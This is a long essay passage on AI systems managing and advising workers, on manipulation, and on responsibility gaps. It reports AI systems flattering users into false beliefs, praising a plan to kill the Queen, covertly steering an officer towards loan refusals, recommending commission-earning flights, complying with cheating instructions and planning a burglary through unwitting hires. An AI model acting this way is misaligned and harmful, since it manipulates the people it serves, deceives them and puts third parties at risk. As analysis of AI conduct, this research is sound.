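Luna acts most like an independent manager when it grants leave. Nobody at Andon Labs told it to approve every request, and its approvals took effect even when that meant closing the shop. The dismissal is much weaker evidence of an AI in control, though it attracted far more attention. People began the process, supplied the decisive fact and carried out the result. At Uber, software decides which driver gets each trip, at a speed no manager could match, while the company controls the overall pattern of assignments.

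The reply is strongest in the case of the warehouse quota. If a picker hurts her back because the scanner sets too fast a pace, saying "the algorithm decided" hides the manager who chose the pace, and treating the software as the boss would help that manager avoid blame. The reply is weaker for a worker who wants a decision changed. A driver who learns that Uber ultimately controls the app still has nobody to talk to. People who define liberty as freedom from domination would object to his being subject to a power he can't question, even if he were paid well.

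In none of the cases does an AI control workers in place of a company. An agent on RentAHuman could most easily come to do so, if its owner gave it money and a vague goal and then forgot about it. Petersson expects AI systems to run whole companies and to become employers themselves. Even without legal recognition, an AI would in effect be an employer if the legal employer signed whatever the AI proposed and lost the knowledge needed to do anything else.

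### Rules for automated bosses

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under general EU law, a directive binds states, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline can't directly enforce it against a private company such as Uber. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

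The directive requires the following of platforms:

- **Monitoring.** They may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, her private conversations, or anything she does while she is neither working nor offering to work. They may not use data to predict whether she will join a union.
- **Information.** They must tell workers which automated systems they use, what data these collect, and which factors matter most in decisions.
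- **Oversight.** They must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. The people who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to override them, and protection from punishment for doing so.
- **Dismissal.** A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect.
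- **Review.** A worker may ask for a review of such a decision and must get a reasoned answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

These protections cover self-employed workers as well as employees. The directive also makes it easier for workers to be recognised as employees, because once facts indicate direction and control, the platform has to prove that the worker is not an employee.

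Uber's reviewers in Kraków were human, so a rule that only required a human decision might have changed nothing. The requirements that reviewers be competent and protected from punishment are therefore at least as important as the rule on dismissal.

The directive wouldn't help the loan officer whose bank ranks her by speed, because an ordinary employer isn't a platform. Nor would it cover an Amazon warehouse, or a shop like Andon Market if one opened in Paris. It might or might not cover RentAHuman. The directive applies to businesses that organise people's work with automated systems, so a site that only displayed offers and requests probably wouldn't be covered.

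California regulates the pace of warehouse work. AB 701, a state law in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota that applies to them and the penalties for missing it. Employers may not discipline workers for missing a quota that they didn't disclose or that leaves no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or the toilet. Workers who believe a quota broke these rules can request 90 days of their own speed data.

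In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 each. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas and assesses workers against their peers. The commissioner considered that kind of comparison exactly what the law was meant to stop. The 20 loan officers were in a similar position, because none of them could have found out in advance how many files would be enough.

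## Can an AI that only advises come to control the person it advises?

Uber's software can assign trips, and Luna could close a shop by granting leave, because a company gave each of them that power. An AI that only advises has no such power, and the person it advises is free to ignore it. But control means being able to bring about the state one prefers, with or without permission, so an adviser who could get someone to do whatever the adviser wanted would control that person.

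Suppose the bank gives its loan officer an AI assistant that summarises each file and discusses it with her, but can't approve or refuse anything. The risk director wants fewer loans and sets the assistant to learn which summaries lead to refusals. She refuses more often when a summary opens with a gap in income, so the assistant starts opening summaries that way. She still makes every decision, and nobody has ordered her to refuse more loans.

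### Persuasion, manipulation and control

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, but he has failed to convince her with reasons and doesn't want to use force. He might instead charm her, make her feel guilty or exaggerate the advantages of what he wants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, applies the distinction to chatbots. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them.

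Three questions drawn from this literature help to judge a particular case:

- Does the influence bypass the person's judgement?
- Does it steer her towards a goal she doesn't share?
- Could she notice it and resist?

The bank's assistant does badly on all three. The order in which a summary presents information is no reason to refuse a loan. The officer wants to lend to people who will repay, but the director wants fewer loans. The officer sees only her own summaries, so she can't discover that they could have begun differently.

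These answers make the influence objectionable, but influence must also be reliable to count as control. If the officer used to refuse 30 applicants in 100 and now refuses 31, the assistant has manipulated her but has very little control. If the director could pick any refusal rate between 20 and 60 per cent and get it within a week, he would control her lending through the assistant. An honest adviser might also convince her nearly every time, but only while the reasons were good, so that adviser couldn't get her to do just anything.

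### Hypernudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging its customers. Yeung (2017) argues in *'Hypernudge'* that personal data make this modest technique much stronger.

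Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump is the same for everyone, so it slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers. Google Maps gives each driver a route, and if she ignores a turn, it uses live traffic data to work out a new one from her current position. A hypernudge continually rearranges a person's choices in this way, in response to her own behaviour and to trends among all users. It also sends data back to its designer, who may use them for other purposes. The software therefore runs a loop of perception, choice and action much like the officer's, except that it acts on a person.

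Google Maps does fairly well on the three questions, since the driver wants to arrive quickly, hears each suggestion and can turn elsewhere. Yeung is more worried about companies with other motives, and about techniques that exploit mental weaknesses even for a good purpose. One of her examples is an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them, to see whether emotions spread. Scale matters too, because a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people.

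Yeung's argument that hypernudges are powerful is theoretical, and later evidence suggests that personalisation has a more modest effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested 19 language models on 76,977 people, found that tailoring arguments to the individual made comparatively little difference. Closer tailoring is already possible. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot in a virtual-reality headset adapted its arguments to people's heart rate and pupil size, at first without their knowledge. With only 24 participants, the study was too small to show how much such tailoring adds.

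Commercial chatbots also adapt to their users. Just before the 2026 US midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The lean was less clear when the researchers repeated the audit after the election. A user couldn't easily notice this lean, but it hardly steers her towards somebody else's goal, because it favours the party she already supports.

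Advertising could supply such a goal. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026) describes a study of 23 models acting as travel assistants. Each could recommend a cheap flight or a more expensive one that earned its operator a commission. The instructions hinted at the operator's interest but didn't order the models to serve it. The models differed, but even this hint could lead a model to recommend a flight that wasn't the best one for the customer.

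### Open argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, with four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table compares each group's effect with that of a non-political chat.

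| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

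The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds, including the time the other person spent typing.

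It is debatable whether this bypasses anyone's judgement, because the AI did offer reasons, and facts appear to account for most of the effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. A chatbot that had to persuade without evidence reduced belief much less.

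But people can't check a claim every 23 seconds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the damage. People in these conversations use their own judgement, but they apply it mostly to information that the adviser supplies.

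The effects are large for a single conversation but fall well short of control. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The AI still failed to persuade 52 per cent of them. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

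Most of the change in opinion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An adviser who wanted lasting control of someone's opinions would have to keep talking to that person. But fading offers no protection if a single decision, made before the effect wears off, is enough. If the bank's assistant persuades the officer to refuse an application, the letter goes out the same day, and the officer's change of mind months later doesn't help the applicant.

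### Covert argument and warnings

Outside an experiment, people seldom sit through a 14-minute argument about a policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more natural setting with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

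The covert chatbot hid a goal its users didn't share, but its influence on them was far too weak to count as control. It had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the open conversation was entirely about that subject, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy makes arguments weaker. The bank's assistant would have an easier task, because its subject comes up in every file.

Hidden influence can be stronger when the AI takes part in the work. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports an experiment in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from a biased AI. Their own views moved towards the AI's position, and warning them about the bias before or after the task made no difference.

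Other research suggests that the content of a warning matters. Labelling messages as AI-written made little difference in a study of 1,601 Americans described in Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*. Policy messages shifted support by nearly 10 points whether readers believed that an AI or a human expert had written them. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. People evidently resist better when they know that an adviser is trying to persuade them than when they know only that it is an AI. The writers may have been harder to protect because they were busy with their own texts and didn't treat the suggestions as arguments to answer.

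### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. In the paper, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions.

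Severe potential was rare. Its most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

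The researchers think these figures are probably a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. But Claude also classified the conversations, and these events are so rare that wrongly flagging 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 would roughly double the count of distorted beliefs.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that the users with false beliefs hadn't noticed the influence. Training a chatbot simply to win approval might therefore make the problem worse. On 360 test prompts, the model of user preferences that Anthropic uses in training neither encouraged nor discouraged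 such answers.

Claude seldom steered these users towards a goal of its own. Distorted beliefs usually grew from flattery. The user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Invented facts were much less common. A user who comes to believe in this way that her colleagues are spying on her has lost some control over her life, but the AI hasn't gained that control.

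### Handing over judgement willingly

A person can come to depend on an AI to think for her without being persuaded of anything. Some of Claude's users asked it for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner, and others asked whether to shower or eat first, though no argument had led them to do so. In automation bias, by contrast, a person still means to judge for herself but follows the machine too readily.

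Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a driver with GPS has lost nothing important if she can no longer navigate by the stars. A person can exercise control by deciding to rely on an adviser, much as a loan officer exercises judgement when she compares her record with the software's and then follows its score almost every time.

A person who hands over a decision is still using her control. She loses control when she can't take the decision back, because she no longer recognises bad advice or can't manage without advice. Adults may be entitled to give up even this ability, as some people do in religious orders, and their consent may mean that nobody has wronged them, but they still lose control.

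Many ordinary cases fall in between. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a survey of about 4,000 Americans, some of whom discussed inflation and their finances with an AI for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed both planned and actual spending but did little to change people's understanding of economics. The advice was open and concerned their own budgets, so it does well on two of the three questions. It does less well on the third, because people who don't know why they are cutting back may not know when to stop.

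### From one user to a whole society

The evidence suggests that chatbots can strongly influence an individual user in conversations she agrees to have, but most of that influence fades within months. There is little evidence that today's chatbots can reliably steer her in whatever direction they or their owners choose. Serious dependence and delusion occur in a small share of conversations, mainly among people who seek out agreement or instructions.

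An AI's effect on a society depends first on how many people it reaches. One American political firm sent more than 3 million AI-assisted text messages before the 2026 midterms, which led to about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. If each text went to a different person and every conversation moved opinion by 13 points, the average shift among recipients would be 0.15 points. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the laboratory results have carried over to real campaigns. But the Democrats won those midterms by a landslide, which would hide small effects. Experts quoted in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* also warn that some covert operations may not have been discovered.

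Experiments on individuals compare people who used an AI in a certain way with people who didn't, so they can't detect changes that affect both groups alike. If every newspaper and friend had already adopted a chatbot's framing of an issue, the control group would have adopted it too. Studies of single conversations also can't show whether widespread dependence on AI would gradually reduce human influence over institutions.

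Advice that is harmless when one person takes it can also do harm when everyone does. A household that spends less has more savings, but if millions of households cut back in the same month, shops lose sales and some of them lose income. Similarly, if one bank's assistant leads its officer to refuse the woman with the van, she can try another bank, where someone may read her file differently. But if every bank uses the same assistant, she may be refused everywhere, even though no one controlled the officers.

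## Who answers for the outcome under each arrangement?

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an outcome. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known what she was doing or been in a position to find out. A loan officer who refuses the woman with the van because a rule requires it fails the control condition. An officer with 30 seconds per file fails the knowledge condition, because she has no time to learn about the operation. In both cases someone else can be held responsible, such as the director who made the rule or the manager who set the pace. Philosophers disagree about whether there will always be such a person when a machine makes the decision.

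### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the way people divide responsibility for ordinary devices. If a man burns down his house with a candle that burned normally, he is responsible. If the candle exploded, the manufacturer is. An operating manual, or common knowledge about candles, tells the user what the device will do and so gives him control over it. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this division:

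1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use adapts to its surroundings and makes mistakes as it explores, so its maker can't predict or fully check what it will do.
3. Its operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
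4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks this unrealistic because simpler ones can't do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall on average, but it couldn't have predicted this wait.

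The bank's software fits the second premise only partly. Its developers trained it on past loans and can test it on thousands of old files before using it on new ones. This would tell them roughly how often it goes wrong, though not in which cases. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, because a good average does not rule out a particular error. Much of the later dispute depends on whether he was right.

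Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. His argument works by elimination:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can justly be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise the enemy's lives count for nothing, and nobody can prosecute war crimes.
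2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyer of the weapon's limits. An autonomous system can also choose differently from what they intended, and Sparrow compares them to the parents of grown-up children.
3. The commanding officer isn't responsible, because her orders influence the machine's choice of target without determining it.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer.

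Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. An army could blame the officer anyway, but that would be unjust. He sees the same problem with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to blame. He didn't think the weapons of 2007 were this independent. He considered them closer to artillery, where the officer who orders it to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

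### Is anyone really missing?

The artillery comparison may apply to more advanced weapons too. An officer who can't control which target a machine picks still controls whether it takes off, where it flies and for how long. She therefore controls a risk, and people often have to answer for risks. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who uses it knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable can be responsible for the harm it does.

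Suppose tests show that the bank's software wrongly refuses about eight of its 400 applicants a day. The risk director doesn't know which eight, but does know the number, and could reduce it by paying for more phone calls. The director is therefore answerable for the error rate, the kind of statistic that Matthias dismissed. Whether the director also deserves blame depends on how hard the errors were to prevent. If an hour of an officer's time would halve them, failing to provide that hour is hard to excuse.

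Nyholm also doubts that today's machines act independently enough to create a responsibility gap. He compares them to a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. If an adult robs a bank with an armed child who does most of the work, the adult is responsible. People likewise set goals for machines and supervise their work, so Nyholm thinks the hard question is usually which of those people is responsible.

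Companies have answered that question differently. When a Google test car hit a bus in February 2016, the company accepted some of the responsibility. After a fatal crash that May involving a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands broadly how it works. At the bank, the officer may be able to stop a refusal, but the software follows the risk director's preferences, and the developers understand it best. Several people could therefore be responsible. Nyholm accepts that there could be nobody responsible if people lost control of a machine altogether.

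*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. It opposes both the pessimists who would restrict AI because of such a gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it.

Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but consider them harmless. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a version of this view from Simpson and Müller. A bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on the same terms, provided that it reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care with AI involves, so the argument assumes what is in dispute. The reply is fair, but some failures would be careless by any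 standard, such as a bank never testing its software on applicants with a gap in their income.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two equally sick patients might be an example. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel responsible for the other's death although she did nothing wrong, and a machine could spare her that burden. But somebody would still have to answer for handing the choice to a machine. The bank also can't use this argument as an excuse, because the van loan was not a tragic choice. A phone call would have revealed the right answer.

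Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest filling the gap by consent instead. A person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for what autonomous machines do. The bank's chief executive could make such a promise, and might have to resign if the software did serious harm. The promise would oblige her to answer for an error she could neither foresee nor prevent, but it wouldn't make her guilty of it.

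### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate runs together four kinds of responsibility, each of which can go missing separately:

- **Culpability** is deserving blame for a wrong. It is missing if everyone involved in the refusal has a good excuse.
- **Moral accountability** is being able to explain one's reasons to other people. It is missing if the officer can't tell the woman why the score was 22 per cent, just as a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis that came from an AI.
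- **Public accountability** is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum that can judge them. It would matter if the loan came from a state fund instead of a bank.
- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. It is missing if the developers don't think that wrongful refusals are their concern, or know that they are but lack the skill or motivation to look for them.

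Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with blame. Simpson and Müller may be right that society can tolerate having no one to blame, but the woman with the van still needs to know why the bank refused her. A tool that explained each score would help the officer tell her, but wouldn't give the developers a reason to look for errors. Nyholm's questions are useful even before anyone has done anything wrong, because answering them identifies who should be watching the software.

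Responsibility gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. Political theorists had already described a "problem of many hands", in which an organisation causes harm through many small contributions, none of them bad enough to blame anyone for. AI can increase the number of people who contribute. In public agencies, according to research that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite, computer systems have moved discretion from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts whom citizens never meet. Some of these experts work for private contractors. Virginia Eubanks has described contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain the errors in systems that American states used to allocate welfare.

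### Too much blame for the wrong person

In practice, an organisation can usually find somebody to take the blame, even where philosophers worry that nobody will deserve it. A 2019 article by Madeleine Clare Elish discusses the "moral crumple zone", a term taken from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

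The officer with 30 seconds per file is in this position. Her name is on the refusal and the computer has recorded her approval, so the bank can truthfully say that a trained employee reviewed the application. The applicant doesn't know about the manager who set the pace. Sparrow's commanding officer faces a similar risk, because blaming the commander is the obvious way to ensure that somebody is responsible.

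A gap in culpability can create a crumple zone. Nyholm describes what John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a fitting target. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the frustrated wish to punish may encourage people to look for a scapegoat, and the person nearest the machine is the easiest to find.

One way to tell a scapegoat from a careless employee is to ask what a competent person would have done in the same position. If a careful officer with 30 seconds would also have missed the operation, dismissing this one won't protect the next applicant. But an officer who had ten minutes and didn't make the phone call bears some of the responsibility if most officers would have made it in that time. By this test, the operator in the Tempe crash deserved some of the blame, because an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

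### Do people cheat more when a machine does it for them?

Some people may find a machine's unpredictability convenient, although the argument for a gap treats it as a problem that people would like to avoid. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people played a game with ten rolls of a die. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

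| How the participant made the reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, one group again reported its own rolls, while the rest could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with the choice delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

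The last figure uses a somewhat strict definition of honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when the researchers measured how much people overstated their rolls. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants with a dial cheated as much as they could. Participants could earn at most 60 cents, so the experiments can't show how people behave when a fortune or a career is at stake.

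Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of spelling out a lie. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two". Yet participants probably understood what would happen. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do with each set of example data, the most common answers were correct. Someone who turned the dial to profit therefore had control and knowledge and couldn't plausibly claim a responsibility gap.

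Now suppose the bank's risk director tells the developers to maximise profit and never asks how the software does it. If the software learns to refuse people who have recently been ill, the director can truthfully say that nobody ordered this. The experiments are a reason to be suspicious of that excuse. Ignorance excuses someone only if she couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and the director could have avoided hers by asking.

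In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions in the dice game asked for some cheating. The experiments showed no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, and in a similar game about declaring income for tax, the difference was small.

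When the instructions asked for full cheating in the dice game, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and human agents 42 per cent, although the humans gave up a bonus by refusing. In the tax game, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. Three other models behaved similarly. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, while general reminders about honesty did much less.

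These results matter for companies that replace clerks with software. When a manager asks clerks to do something dishonest, some will refuse. If the software always complies, the company loses this protection, even if its managers are no more dishonest than before.

### The seven arrangements

The last column of the table shows who should have to explain the refusal of the woman with the van, and accept any blame for it, under each arrangement. Under every arrangement, the bank itself may also owe her compensation.

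| Arrangement | Who had the ability and authority to prevent the refusal? | Who is likely to get the blame? | Who should answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as instrument | The officer, if she had time to ring | The officer | The officer |
| AI advises | The officer, if she had time and was free to depart from the score | The officer, because she had the final say | The officer, or the manager if the pace or the penalties left her no real choice |
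| AI proposes and a person approves | The officer had the authority, but her ability depended on the time per file | The officer, because she approved it | The officer if she had ten minutes; the manager if she had 30 seconds |
| AI acts and a person may veto | The officer could have stopped this refusal, but she couldn't check all 400 decisions | The officer, for failing to stop it | The risk director for how many files went unread; the officer for how she chose the ones she read |
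| AI acts alone within preset limits | Nobody, once the software had the file; earlier, the risk director and the developers | "The algorithm", or nobody | The risk director for the limits; the developers for the testing |
| Control is traded between the two | The officer, if she received the file; otherwise those who set the rules for handing files over | The officer, if she was the last to have it | The officer for files she received with enough time; the risk director for those the software kept |
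| AI directs people | The officer could have entered a different answer but wasn't allowed to | The officer, or "the algorithm" | The managers who run the software; the officer only if she knew that the refusal was wrong and kept quiet |

The officer is likely to get the blame in most rows, but she deserves most of it in only a few. The veto is the hardest case. She can examine 48 of the day's 400 files, and if she picks them at random there is a 12 per cent chance that the woman's is among them. She could have stopped any one refusal, including this one, but she couldn't have checked them all because the risk director had limited her to 48 files. It would be fair to criticise her if she chose those files badly, for example by reading the first 48 in alphabetical order when she could have searched for files with an unexplained gap in income.

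Advice can also hide who is responsible. If a risk director orders that an AI assistant's summaries be slanted towards refusal, and the officer who uses them doesn't know, the director should answer for the extra refusals because the director knows about the slant and controls it.

A real gap in culpability is most likely when the software acts alone. Even then, the gap exists only if the bank tested the software on unusual applicants, monitored its results and made it easy to appeal, and the refusal came from a fault that these precautions couldn't reasonably have revealed. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though the bank should still reopen the file. A bank that skipped these precautions can't use the software's complexity as an excuse.

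### When a worker carries out an AI's instruction

An officer who enters a refusal because the software told her to is doing what many employees do for human managers. If she knows nothing about the operation, she has done nothing wrong. If she has spoken to the applicant and knows that the refusal is a mistake, she should at least report it. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the human agents didn't carry out orders to cheat as much as possible, so it's reasonable to expect some resistance. But those agents risked only a small bonus, while the officer might lose her job.

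At Andon Market, the AI manager's staff had a legal employer who could answer for the AI. A person who accepts a single task from an AI agent through a website such as RentAHuman may not know who is behind the agent or what the task is for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines what happens if the task turns out to be part of a crime.

An AI agent whose user asked it only to obtain some goods cheaply might hire one person to photograph the back door of a warehouse, another to buy bolt cutters and a third to park a van nearby. None of them knows about the others. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. The three workers don't have one, and under the innocent agent principle, their liability is likely to depend on what they knew. The user didn't want a burglary. The AI agent planned it, but the law treats an AI as software or property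 and doesn't recognise it as having a mind.

Human planners can't escape liability so easily. In English law, anyone who intentionally encourages or helps another person to commit a crime can be guilty of it as if she had committed it herself. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Krook thinks a person who had said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

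Krook proposes to close this gap by making users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so a court could convict them without proof of intent or carelessness. Knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards would be a separate offence requiring intent, and developers would be liable for wider harm to the public. Strict liability is much easier to justify for users than for workers. A user chooses the goal, provides the money and can set limits on what the agent may do, while the man who parks the van knows only that someone paid him to park it. A law that let courts convict him without evidence that he suspected anything would make him a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for an outcome he had little control over.

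### Paying and explaining when nobody is to blame

The law can decide who pays and who has to explain, though it can't make anyone deserve blame. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Nyholm describes a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that all users of automated cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, because each creates a similar risk. A legislature could require banks to compensate every loan applicant whom their systems wrongly refuse. The woman with the van would then have to show that the refusal was wrong, but not that anyone at the bank had been careless.

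A legislature can also require an explanation from whoever holds the records. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI can make this easier, because a system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected, whereas decisions people make under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. But the records have to cover the organisation as well as the machine. A log that shows only the officer's approval would strengthen the case against her, even if it was one of 400 files she had to approve that day and she had 30 seconds to do it. Including those facts would provide evidence that her manager was responsible.

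Neither payment nor explanation guarantees that anyone will prevent the next mistake. Suppose the law makes the bank pay $50 for each wrongful refusal, and there are eight a day, for a total of $400. A second officer who spends ten minutes on each of 48 files a day, at $10 a file, would cost $480. Even if she caught all eight mistakes, the bank would save $80 a day by paying the compensation instead of hiring her. The woman with the van would get $50 and an accurate explanation of the software's error, but she still wouldn't have the loan.

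## What makes human oversight real, and what does the law require?

Liability alone won't make a bank catch its mistakes if compensating wrongly refused applicants costs less than hiring a second officer. Legislators have therefore begun to require human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and is prepared and able to intervene to reduce its risks. A bank could appear to comply by giving an officer 30 seconds to review each file. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out what else she would need to oversee the system effectively.

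### Meaningful human control

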